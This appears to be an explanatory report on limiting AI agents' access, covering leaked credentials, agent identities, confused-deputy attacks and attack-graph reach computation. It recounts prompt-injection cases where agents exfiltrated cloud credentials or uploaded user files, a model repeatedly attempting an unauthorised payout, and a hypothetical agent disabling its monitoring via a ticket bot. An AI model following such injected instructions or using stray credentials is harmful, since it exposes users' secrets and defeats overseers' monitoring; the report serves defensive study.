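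Other studies checked whether the keys worked. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) analysed 10 million websites and found 1,748 valid keys to 14 popular services. About half disappeared within two weeks of the researchers reporting them. Ganesan cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 2,117, about 9%, were valid. As *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns, detecting a secret doesn't establish that it was live or that anyone exploited it.

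The most relevant figure for a workstation like H comes from a 2025 attack. Malicious versions of a software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, according to Ganesan, or about two per machine. The malware searched for secrets partly by using AI tools already installed on the machines. These machines are not a random sample, and the count doesn't show how much access each credential gave, but it suggests that the settings file in the example is not unusual.

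### Anthropic's credential exercise

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher, playing an attacker, sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The message looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt, the agent sent the credentials off the machine.

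The agent could read the file and send its contents out over the network, and the model almost never stopped the transfer. Anthropic says the model failed to stop it because its model-level defences rely on the user's intent, and here the instruction came from the user. The company adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

The prompt told Claude which file to read, so the exercise is not evidence that Claude looks for credentials unprompted. Reports of agents seeking tokens during internal use are relevant to that question. Every run used the same prompt, so 24 out of 25 is not a general success rate for such attacks. The figure also measures Claude's behaviour rather than its access, since the file would have been just as readable if Claude had refused all 25 times.

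Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment would have worked, either by blocking the outgoing transfer or by keeping the file away from the agent. In the example laboratory, keeping U's key away from A would be better than blocking outgoing traffic, because A could use the key on W to reach the weights without sending the key outside.

Anthropic's staff later shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat system, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

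### Inherited and separate identities

An investigator who wants to know who changed a checkpoint in W can check the access log, but the answer depends on the identity the agent was working under.

Because of ambient authority, an agent that runs under an employee's login can use every permission on her account, including any she gains later. The log records the agent's actions under her name. According to NIST's post, such an agent can impersonate its user, which makes it hard to prove afterwards who did what. SC Media similarly warns that when agents use login systems built for people, audit logs can't distinguish their actions from a real user's. The practice is nonetheless common. In a March 2026 response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, called credential sharing between people and agents the most pressing security threat to agent systems.

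When agents use a shared service account, the log records the account's name, so their actions aren't attributed to an employee. But if six agents use the account, an investigator can't tell from the log which one acted or who gave it instructions. Sharing an account also tends to widen each agent's access. Each agent needs slightly different permissions and the account must have all of them, so every agent also gets the permissions of the other five. Revoking the account to stop one agent stops them all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how companies typically run service accounts: developers create long-lived credentials and embed them in configuration files, and nobody reviews the permissions again.

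The alternative is to give each agent its own identity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends an identity that is valid for minutes and renews automatically, and a token that lists the person the agent is working for, the task, the permitted tools and an expiry time. The log can then show both the agent and the person it was working for, and an administrator can narrow or revoke the agent's access without affecting anyone else's. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own identity from narrower ones that exist only for a single task or session. With the narrower kind, the investigator could also see which of an agent's jobs changed the checkpoint.

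A separate identity, however, doesn't remove other people's credentials from the agent's environment. Agent A has its own identity with three modest grants, but U's key is still on H, and if A uses that key, W's log will show U's name. The audit trail is accurate only for what an agent does under its own identity, and the agent's access is limited to its own grants only if it can't use anyone else's credentials.

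Anthropic treats it as an open question whether an agent should be a principal in its own right or an extension of its user, and suspects the answer may be a blend. Its desktop product Claude Cowork already resembles one. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, and the machine gets a token with reduced rights for that session. The company can revoke this token without revoking the user's own credentials.

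There is a reasonable case for letting an agent inherit at least some of its user's permissions. If an employee loses access to a project, an agent that depends on her permissions loses it too, whereas an agent with independent grants may keep it until someone notices. This is a reason to make her permissions an upper limit on the agent's, but that limit doesn't require the agent to use her login or have all of her permissions.

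### NIST's questions on agent credentials

The US government has taken up these problems through NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example solutions with industry. The center's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), much of which consists of questions, set out a possible project and invited comments until 2 April.

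Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also ask what would count as strong proof of that identity and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. Revoking U's key would have been the hard part, because somebody would first have had to know that the copy on H existed.

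The paper's questions on authorization are more difficult. One is how to establish least privilege, meaning no more access than the work requires, when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. An administrator can list the files a backup program will touch, but an agent asked to find out why a test fails might have good reason to open almost any file. Another question is whether permissions can change as the agent's situation changes, for example when it gains a new tool or combines data that are more sensitive together than apart. Other questions are how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how it could convey what it intends to do, and how to handle authority that a person delegates to it.

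Booth and colleagues ask how to make an agent's record of its actions and intent tamper-proof, how to trace each action back to a human authorization, and what can limit the damage once a prompt injection has succeeded. That damage depends largely on which credentials the agent can reach at the time.

Nearly all of these questions are about credentials that a company issues to an agent. NIST's later post, though, warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. It tells companies to manage keys and tokens properly across the whole enterprise, not only for their agents.

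The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST followed it in October 2026 with ten design principles. Under these, every agent would have its own accountable identity, minimal access that is temporary and revocable, and a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

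## How can a more privileged tool act for an agent?

An agent can also affect something beyond its own permissions by sending a request to a more privileged program. The agent is allowed to send the request, and the program carries it out with its own permissions. The agent's code doesn't have to run under another account, and the agent doesn't need to see a credential. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, after an incident at a computing company in the late 1970s.

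### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept the compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used and stored these statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

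SYSX also contained the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the output overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say which part of the program was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, and it became wrong when someone gave the compiler the licence, even though the code hadn't changed. To notice the problem, the staff would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because SYSX contained other sensitive files. Refusing to write to SYSX at all would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to send output there.

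Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources. The user who ran it gave it authority over the user's files, and the licence gave it authority over SYSX. The compiler should have used the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler couldn't specify which authority to use, and the operating system accepted either.

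Tymshare tried adding a command that let a program choose which of its two sources of authority to use. With the user's authority selected, the request to open the billing file would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

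### A formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the problem for AI agents. They represent permissions as a set of pairs, in which the first member may access or influence the second. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for a logged-in user and both of these hold:

(user, target) ∉ Permissions

(agent, target) ∈ Permissions

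In their example, an employee asks a company's agent to show her everyone's salaries. She has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it performs administrative tasks there. If it runs the query with its own permissions instead of hers, she sees the salaries.

A defender can check both lines against access records, but they also describe much normal work. Tymshare's users presumably had no right to edit the statistics file, but whenever one of them ran the compiler, it wrote to that file, as the company intended. Whether an action is misuse depends on what the deputy is supposed to do for that requester, which the permissions alone don't show.

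A defender can still use the condition as a search, by listing every program that takes requests from an agent and marking those that can reach something the agent can't. Since the pairs don't distinguish reading from writing, a defender concerned with weights would need to search once for read access and once for write access.

### When the agent is the deputy

Agents make this confusion more likely because they separate roles that ordinary software tends to combine. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the person who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. A valid credential therefore doesn't establish that the person who requested the task had any right to the action.

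An agent can be misled by its user, as in the salary example, or by text it reads. Researchers disagree about whether an agent misled by text is a confused deputy. Siu and colleagues classify this case separately as indirect prompt injection, which requires both an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's task. By this definition, an online recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake something at 350°F is harmless, while an email that tells an agent to send away customer data is an attack. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow untrusted content.

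The distinction affects which check would work. Comparing the employee's permissions with the agent's would stop the salary query. It might not stop the email, because the user whose inbox the agent is reading may be entitled to read customer data and send it. Surapani and colleagues propose maintaining two graphs, one of who delegated authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from, and checking both whenever the agent calls a tool.

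*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports that common software for building agents makes neither check by default. "Capability gating" here means deciding which tools an agent has, and is unrelated to capabilities in the sense of unforgeable tickets. The paper audited the public source code of two general frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examined whether, after a model chooses a tool and fills in the details, the software checks that those values are allowed and refuses if it can't establish that they are.

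By default, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all restrict which tools the model can choose, but none checks more than the form of the model's values. LangChain usually checks that form before it runs the tool, and LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of actions and a restricted key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks, including human approval. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may have further controls.

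Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated merchant and a fixed model output containing a call to redirect the merchant's payouts to an unauthorised account. LangChain's default path made the change, and a companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex. ScopeGate, a checker written for the paper, blocked the identical call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. It takes its rules from settings that the model can't influence and blocks any call that the rules don't cover.

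| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared unauthorised calls | Refused all 48 |
| 40 rounds against a model that received the reasons for each refusal | Refused all 29 unauthorised attempts |
| 10 legitimate calls | Allowed all 10 |
| 10 payment trials with Latam-GPT, a Latin American model | The model attempted the unauthorised payout every time, and ScopeGate refused every time |

The finding about defaults is solid because anyone can check it in the code, though it applies only to the versions examined. The test results are weaker evidence because one person wrote both the checker and the prepared attacks. An early version of ScopeGate approved a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that passed a simple comparison with the limit.

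ScopeGate also leaves part of Hardy's problem unsolved. The paper says that authorisation should take the requester into account, but the published procedure compares a call with the operator's list without checking who asked. It would block a payment to an unknown account, but it would give a personnel manager and a new employee the same answer about salaries unless the operator set up separate rules for each.

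### Approved destinations

Network rules can similarly give an agent more access than intended. Claude Cowork, the desktop product that keeps its credentials outside its virtual machine, limits which internet addresses the machine can contact. The approved addresses include one for Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work.

An outside party reported a way around this limit. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy that handled all outgoing traffic allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

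Anthropic had thought of the list as the places Claude could talk to. It concluded that approving an address grants every function available there, which in this case included storing files for any account holder. Its new proxy accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use a key that arrived in a file. The proxy has to run inside the machine because the company's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

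The same reasoning applies if a network rule in the example laboratory lets workstation H contact an internal storage server so that agent A can download public test questions. If the checkpoint store W is on the same server, the rule also lets A send requests to W, and some of them would succeed because of the key left on H. Whoever approves the rule should therefore list everything the server can do for every account, not just the download that A needs.

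### When the agent is the requester

For an agent's own access, the more important case is the one where the agent makes the request and a bot, scheduler or conversion service is the deputy. Nobody has to mislead the agent, and it may not even know that its request does anything unusual.

In the example laboratory, the ticket bot B could have write access to the monitor settings M so that engineers can file a ticket to exclude a machine from monitoring while they repair it. In this design, B checks that the ticket is complete but not whether the requester may change M, because only engineers could file tickets when B was written. Later, the laboratory lets A file tickets to report broken test machines. Nobody edits B, just as nobody edited Tymshare's compiler, but A can now change M by filing an exclusion ticket.

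A's permission list correctly shows that A may send requests to B, but to find the path, a defender also has to list the types of ticket B accepts, what B's account does in response to each, and who may ask for it. B could then refuse monitoring tickets from agents or hold them until an engineer approves. Holding them would add an approval condition to the path. The engineer needs to see that the request came from A, and so does anyone who later reads M's log, which would otherwise show B as the source of the change.

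A scheduler or a file conversion service can be a deputy for the same reason. A scheduler accepts a description of a job and runs it under an account with access to storage, regardless of the requester's own access. In principle, these services take requests rather than code, but a job description can name a program to run, and some file formats can contain code. Two disclosures from 2024 depended on this, and both involved access to model weights.

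### Hugging Face's conversion service

Hugging Face runs a large public site for sharing models. Many of the models used a Python format that can contain code, which runs when a program loads the file. The company developed a safer format, Safetensors, that stores only weights, and offered a service to convert older models. The service loaded the old file, wrote a new one, and used an account called SFconvertbot to propose adding it to the model's repository. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, including someone else's.

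HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024) showed that the conversion service loaded older-format files without restriction, so code in a submitted model would run inside the service. SFconvertbot's token was in the same environment. With that token, someone who controlled only one uploaded model could propose changes to any repository on the site under the bot's trusted name.

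These were only proposals, so a model's owner had to approve each change. This was a weak safeguard. HiddenLayer found that owners widely accepted the bot's changes without dispute, and that both Google and Microsoft had accepted some. An owner can't judge a file of weights by reading it. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, though that number measures how much people relied on it, not how many models were tampered with.

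Someone who had taken over the service could also obtain the own token of any user who asked it to convert a private repository, and use that token to read all of the user's private models. HiddenLayer ran a test model through the live converter but didn't take SFconvertbot's token. It used its own replica to study whether altered code would persist between users.

Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) had identified the flaw in the conversion script eleven months earlier and recommended a loading option that restricts files to weights. The auditors marked its severity as undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its site or what protections it had there. They could find the flaw by reading the code, but its severity depended on where the code ran and which account's token the code could access.

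By March 2026, the script that Hugging Face published for the service used the recommended option. This closes the route through the model file, but it doesn't by itself reduce what SFconvertbot's token can do if someone reaches it another way.

### Vertex AI's service accounts

Vertex AI is Google's cloud platform for training and running models. Its customers keep their work in projects, and Google creates service accounts called service agents to act in those projects on the customers' behalf. *ModeLeak*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, described two ways to misuse such accounts (reported by The Hacker News, November 2024).

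One path began with permission to create a custom training job. The job ran under an account named the Custom Code Service Agent, which could read, write and delete everything in the project's storage. The other path involved deploying a model that someone had altered to run their own code. The model's account had read-only permissions, which were enough to copy every model deployed in the project, including adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Google had disabled the export button for tuned language models on its website, but the account could still copy their adapters directly from storage.

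According to Unit 42, Google fixed both problems, but researchers have since found other routes to powerful service agents on the platform. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026) described one through Ray, a library for running large computing jobs, and another through the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents. Unit 42's *Double Agents* examined the hosting service again in March 2026.

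| Service account | Starting permission | What the account could reach | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Code Service Agent, 2024 | Create a training job | Read and write all of the project's storage | Fixed the reported problem |
| Custom online prediction account, 2024 | Deploy a model | Read every deployed model and adapter | Fixed the reported problem |
| Custom Code Service Agent, January 2026 | View a Ray cluster | Read and write the project's storage | "Working as intended" |
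| Reasoning Engine Service Agent, January and March 2026 | Update or deploy an agent | Read all of the project's storage; also chat sessions and agent memories | Revised its documentation after Unit 42 shared its findings, and advised customers to use their own accounts |

The Custom Code Service Agent appears twice because closing one route to an account doesn't remove the account's permissions. The 2026 route also started from a weaker permission, one included in the standard "Viewer" role, whose name suggests read-only access. Google limited the token that this route exposed, and Shparaga and Hasson confirmed that it couldn't manage other identities. But the token could still write to storage, so if a project kept its checkpoints there, someone with the Viewer role had a way to change the model's weights.

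Shparaga and Hasson call these routes confused deputy attacks because the user gains privileges that the original action doesn't require. Hardy's compiler differs slightly because it never ran the user's code. The formal condition covers both cases, but they need different remedies. A compiler that follows a misleading file name needs a way to specify whose authority it is using. A service that runs a stranger's code needs an account with little authority. Unit 42 reports that Google now recommends roughly this, advising customers to replace the default service agent with an account that has only the permissions their agent needs.

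### What capabilities prevent

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, so that each request carries its own authority. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. The compiler would no longer look up file names, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not ask the compiler to write to it. The compiler would still have authority from two sources, but it would have to choose one for each write.

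This prevents a requester from gaining access to an object just by naming it, so Tymshare would have kept its billing records. But the protection depends on who hands out the capabilities. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, reworks the example so that a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. The slides specify that the launcher has limited authority. If it had broad rights and opened any file the user named, it would replace the compiler as the confused deputy.

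Agents make most of their requests in text, which names a resource without carrying the authority to change it. If a ticket asks B to exclude machine 7 from monitoring, B has to use its own authority to exclude it. The laboratory couldn't require every requester to hold a capability for all of M, because B exists to make changes that its users can't make directly. It could instead issue engineers a capability to exclude one machine for one day, and issue none to A. Capabilities make that decision enforceable, but somebody still has to decide that A shouldn't have one.

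They also don't prevent an agent from misusing authority it properly holds. In the Cowork case, the upload carried its own authority, the attacker's key, which was valid for the attacker's account. The mistake was in the choice of files to send. Keys for internet services are text, so an agent can pick one up by reading. A stricter form of capability, such as an open file, would have helped somewhat. According to UT Austin's slides, a program can obtain an open file only by inheriting it or receiving it from another program, so text in a document can't supply one.

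Code that takes over a deputy can use every capability the deputy has, so giving the deputy fewer capabilities limits the damage. If each request to Hugging Face's service had carried only the right to propose a change to one repository, a hijacked conversion could have affected only that repository. The service would also have needed a fresh process for every request, because altered code could otherwise have stayed in place and collected the rights carried by later users' requests.

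Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems built on access lists and performed very well. He was senior architect at the company that made KeyKOS, a capability system, so his opinion is informed but hardly independent. He also warns that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes did more harm than good, because the resulting systems had the disadvantages of both. An AI developer would probably face that problem, because its cloud accounts, pipelines and bots already depend on access lists.

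## How is an agent's full reach computed?

The example laboratory has only one agent with three grants, so a defender could trace the paths by hand. A large company may have hundreds of thousands of accounts and machines, and a single path can pass through a script, a saved key and a bot, each managed by a different team. Security teams therefore record the connections in a graph and use a program to trace the paths.

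A graph consists of nodes, which here stand for accounts, machines, files and programs, and edges, which connect one node to another. Each edge has a direction, so an edge from X to Y doesn't imply one from Y to X.

### Access graphs and attack-path graphs

An access graph shows who holds which rights. It connects users to groups, groups to roles and roles to resources, and an auditor can use it to check that a company's permissions match its policy. An attack-path graph also shows what else someone could gain by controlling one of those resources. Resources in it can have outgoing edges, because someone who controls a machine or script may gain access to whatever it can use.

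SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) uses a workstation to illustrate the difference between an access graph and an attack-path graph. (SpecterOps develops BloodHound, a tool for finding attack paths, and sells a commercial version.) Suppose one employee administers the workstation and another is logged in to it. An access graph shows that both have rights on the machine. An attack-path graph has an edge from the administrator to the workstation and another from the workstation to the second employee's account, because an administrator can take over a session on a machine she controls. She can therefore reach everything her colleague can, although no access list grants her any of it.

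The two graphs can differ greatly. In July 2024 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in servers running VMware's ESXi software. If a company had connected such a server to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, the server gave full administrative rights to any group with a particular name, even if nobody had created it for that purpose. Permission to create a group could therefore be enough to control the servers. An auditor who looked up the group's members might have found a few trusted administrators, or no group at all. SpecterOps reports that in several companies it found paths to this group from groups as broad as all authenticated users.

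SpecterOps, which sells attack-path graphs, advises defenders to prioritize them over access graphs. Anyone studying an agent needs both, because the access graph shows the agent's nominal privilege and the attack-path graph shows its effective privilege.

### How attack graphs developed

*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, Sandia National Laboratories, 1998) proposed a program that would automatically generate attack graphs for human intruders. The program took templates of generic attack steps with the conditions for each, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's abilities. It matched the templates against the network to produce a graph in which each node was a stage of an attack and each edge was an action leading to another stage. Any path through the graph was an attack, even if nobody had combined those steps before.

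Some edges represented actions by an "unwitting assistant", such as an employee who runs a program that the attacker has altered. The nightly pipeline has the same role for agent A. Phillips and Swiler also gave each edge a probability or a cost to find the most likely attacks. Computing reach is simpler because it only requires checking whether a path exists.

Phillips and Swiler's graphs could become enormous because each node described everything the attacker had gained so far. Ten machines, each either under the attacker's control or not, already allow 1,024 combinations. Phillips and Swiler accepted that generating a node for every combination would be impossible even for small systems.

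*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, from 2002, avoids the problem by assuming monotonicity, which means that nothing an attacker does interferes with their ability to do anything else. The program then doesn't need to track combinations or the order of events. It can keep one growing list of what the attacker has gained, with at most ten entries for ten machines.

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) turned this idea into a practical tool, MulVAL, written in Datalog, a logic language whose programs consist of facts and rules. A fact might record that a certain account owns a certain file. A rule gives a conclusion that follows when all of its conditions are true. One of MulVAL's rules concludes that an attacker who can write to an account's files can gain that account's privileges, because the owner might later run one of those files. The nightly pipeline has essentially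 the same problem.

MulVAL first derives every access that the facts and rules allow, then compares the result with the company's policy and reports any access the policy doesn't permit. The same comparison for an agent gives the difference between its effective and nominal privilege.

Ou and colleagues tried the tool on part of a real network with 700 users. Its scanner found four software flaws on the workstations, but only one led to a breach of the policy. The other three were useful only to someone who already had an account there, and the administrators trusted everyone who did. The administrators fixed the one flaw and left the rest, which avoided restarting machines that had been running for months. But the result depends on where the analysis starts. An agent with an account on one of those workstations would already have the access that the other three flaws require.

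Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, left software flaws out entirely. They worked at Microsoft Research and studied a single large organisation, using data from eight and a half days in March 2007. An edge in their graph means that whoever controls the first node can control the second. There were 351,919 nodes and four types of edge:

| Type of edge | Number |
|---|---|
| Account belongs to a group | 3,695,878 |
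| Group administers a machine | 380,320 |
| Account administers a machine | 309,182 |
| Account has logged in to a machine | 130,796 |

The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where somebody had logged in, and counted how many others an intruder could reach from each. From 981 of them, the answer was more than 1,000. (After the researchers removed selected edges from the graph, this was true of only 41.)

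A machine stores a credential for whoever logs in, so the login edges run from the machine to the account. They make up about 3% of the total, but they are the only edges that lead out of a machine, so every path from one machine to another has to use one. No permission list would contain them, because they come from where people logged in, not from what anyone had allowed. The key that an engineer left on workstation H is the same kind of edge.

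Dunagan and colleagues ignored the time of each login, in effect assuming that people keep returning to the same machines. They also tested the opposite assumption, that each credential disappears as soon as it has served its purpose and no login recurs. In the median case, an intruder still reached more than 700 machines within a day.

BloodHound brought this kind of analysis to a much wider audience. Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released it as a free tool for Active Directory at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in August 2016. *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (2016), DEF CON's summary of their talk, describes how professional testers had worked until then. They gathered credentials, checked which machines those credentials opened, moved to one and started again. They saw the whole path only when they reached its end, and it might not have been the shortest. The first BloodHound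 graph had just three types of node and edge, according to the creators' retrospective, SpecterOps' *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1*.

Robbins says in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that BloodHound finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks, though he is a developer describing his own tool. He also quotes a 2015 remark by John Lambert of Microsoft: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." An AI permission list is the kind of list Lambert meant.

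### Turning records into edges

To compute an agent's reach, a defender first has to collect the agent's connections. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens, and services that will act for the agent. Most of these fit into four groups, whose records tend to be in different places.

| What to collect | Where to look | What the edge connects |
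|---|---|---|
| Grants | Permission lists, cloud roles, repository settings | A principal to a resource |
| Execution relations | Workflow files, schedules, job settings | Code to the account that runs it |
| Credential locations | Scans for secrets, login records, cloud machine settings | A machine or file to an account |
| Tool rights | The tool's code and settings, its account's permissions | A tool to whatever it changes on request |

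An ordinary access review covers the first row. The others take more work, and the last may require someone to read a program's code.

Each record then has to become an edge pointing the right way. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Graph Theory*, a guide for people adding their own data to BloodHound, illustrates this with group membership. The edge has to run from the member to the group, even though the opposite may seem natural, because a member gains all the group's privileges while the group has no control over its members. Edges drawn this way form paths, such as one from a user to a group to anything the group controls.

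The same mistake is easy to make with the nightly pipeline. Whoever writes the code in repository E decides what runner R does, so the arrow should point from E to R. An inventory of systems might well show it pointing from R to E, because R fetches the code from E. The program would then follow A to E and stop there, without finding the weights.

The edges also need types. Write access to E leads to R, but read access doesn't, since a reader can't change what R executes. For workstation H, read access is enough, because anyone who can read a saved token can use it. A simple solution is to give each important resource separate nodes for reading and writing. The checkpoint store W then appears twice, and the program can report that an agent reaches only one of its nodes.

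Some permissions don't give an agent any further access by themselves. BloodHound records these as "non-traversable" edges, which its path search ignores. For example, SpecterOps' *GH_CanAccess* describes the edge between a GitHub token or key and a repository it can access as representing the scope of access rather than a direct attack path. SpecterOps' *jamf_ScriptsNonTraversable* covers permission to edit scripts in Jamf, a system for managing a company's Apple devices. Editing a script doesn't execute it, so the edge isn't traversable unless somebody has also set up a policy to run the script. Similarly, A's permission to write to E would give A no further access if no pipeline ran the code.

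Agents that communicate need edges in both directions. If one agent delegates a task to another, the first influences the second, and the second's reply may influence the first. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* therefore treats even an apparently one-way channel as two-way. This rule will include some connections that never matter in practice, but leaving them out would require knowing how an agent responds to everything it might read.

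### Adding nodes until nothing changes

Once the graph exists, the program starts with a set containing only the agent. It finds the edges that lead from a node in the set to a node outside it, adds those outside nodes to the set, and repeats. When a pass adds nothing, the set is the agent's computed reach.

The mathematical name for the result is the closure of the starting set. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), which applies the idea to the capabilities of AI systems, gives a definition that also covers rules with several conditions. For a single agent A, it comes to this:

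S₀ = {A}

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ ∪ {t : some rule leads to t, and all its conditions are in Sᵢ}

The process must end, because each pass either adds at least one node or is the last. Under the monotonicity assumption, adding one node never removes another, so the order in which the program follows the edges doesn't affect the final set.

The paper also proves that a plan for reaching a goal exists if and only if the goal is in the closure. Some path therefore leads to every node in the closure, at least in the model. If the program records which rule added each node, it can trace the path backwards and show it to the team that owns the resource. MulVAL can also produce such a trace. According to *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025), which applies MulVAL's method to software supply chains, the trace shows which facts and rules led to a compromise.

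In Miller's terms, the computed reach is a version of BA, the bound that combines the layout of permissions with some knowledge of how programs behave. The graph has an edge from the ticket bot to the monitor settings only because someone knows what the bot does with a ticket. If nobody has checked a bot's behaviour, the graph could include an edge from it to everything its account can change, which moves the result closer to Miller's larger set, TA. Choices like these affect how far the result can be trusted.

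### Alternatives and combined conditions

Many nodes can be reached in more than one way, and a graph represents these alternatives as separate edges leading to the same node. If A could change the monitor settings through either a bot or a saved token, closing only one of these paths would not remove A's access.

Other connections require several things at once, and the most important example for agents is an approval condition. If a token works only when a reviewer agrees, the connection should be a single rule with two conditions, the token and the approval. Mathematicians call a rule with several starting points a hyperedge. An ordinary edge from the token to the resource would wrongly imply that the token alone is enough, while leaving the edge out would miss the access that the token and an approval give together.

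An approval counts as missing unless something the agent can already reach can supply it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly defines "blast radius" as everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before a new authorization decision is required. A defender should still include the reviewer's account as a node, because the agent may be able to supply the approval itself if the reviewer has an open session on the agent's machine.

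Combined conditions also occur in ordinary permissions. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* describes two rights over an Active Directory domain (the collection of accounts that the system manages) that are harmless separately but together let someone copy the domain's password data. BloodHound looks for such pairs before any search begins and adds one ordinary edge for each pair it finds, so its path search can ignore conditions. This works well for combinations the developers know about in advance.

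A search that follows only ordinary edges will miss any node that an agent can reach only by combining capabilities. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) calls such nodes "emergent". A defender can find them by computing the reach twice, once with all the rules and once with only the single-condition rules, and looking for nodes that appear only in the first result.

When a rule requires more than one condition, two agents may also reach something together that neither could reach alone. Suppose one agent has a token that needs approval and a second agent can approve its use. Checking each agent separately would find no path to the resource, because each has only one of the two things the rule requires. If the agents can influence each other, a defender has to start the computation with both in the set.

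### Why the computation is fast

The simplest version of the procedure checks every rule on every pass. In the worst case, each pass adds only one node, so the number of checks can approach the number of nodes multiplied by the number of rules. For a graph the size of the one in *Heat-ray*, that would be about 1.6 trillion checks.

A better method gives each rule a counter that starts at the rule's number of conditions. The counter starts at one for an ordinary edge and at two for a token that needs approval. For each node, the program also keeps a list of the rules that use it as a condition. It keeps a queue of nodes that it has added but not yet processed.

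The program takes a node from the queue and subtracts one from the counter of every rule on that node's list. If a counter reaches zero, all of that rule's conditions hold, so the program adds the rule's conclusion to the set and the queue, unless the set already contains it. The program repeats these steps until the queue is empty.

Each node enters the queue at most once, so the program crosses off each condition at most once. The total work is therefore proportional to the size of the graph, measured as the number of nodes plus the total number of conditions. This is called linear time, and it means that a graph twice as large takes about twice as long. If a node can be reached in several ways, each way is a separate rule, and the first rule whose counter reaches zero adds the node. For the *Heat-ray* graph, the program would lower a counter at most 4.5 million times.

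This bound applies to a graph whose rules name particular accounts and machines. MulVAL's rules contain variables, so one rule can stand for many connections, and Ou and colleagues guarantee only that the computation runs in polynomial time. Their engine took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 simulated machines and 15.8 seconds for 2,000, on an ordinary 2005 computer. Doubling the network roughly quadrupled the time, probably because the number of pairs of machines also quadruples. In either case, running the computation is unlikely to be the main difficulty, since MulVAL's scanner needed about four minutes to collect the data from one machine.

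The computation is fast enough that a defender can also run it on hypothetical changes. Ou and colleagues tested whether a network would stay secure if any two of its programs had unknown flaws. Trying every pair took 273 seconds for 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program. A laboratory could similarly compute what an agent would reach if someone left a particular key on its workstation.

### The example worked through

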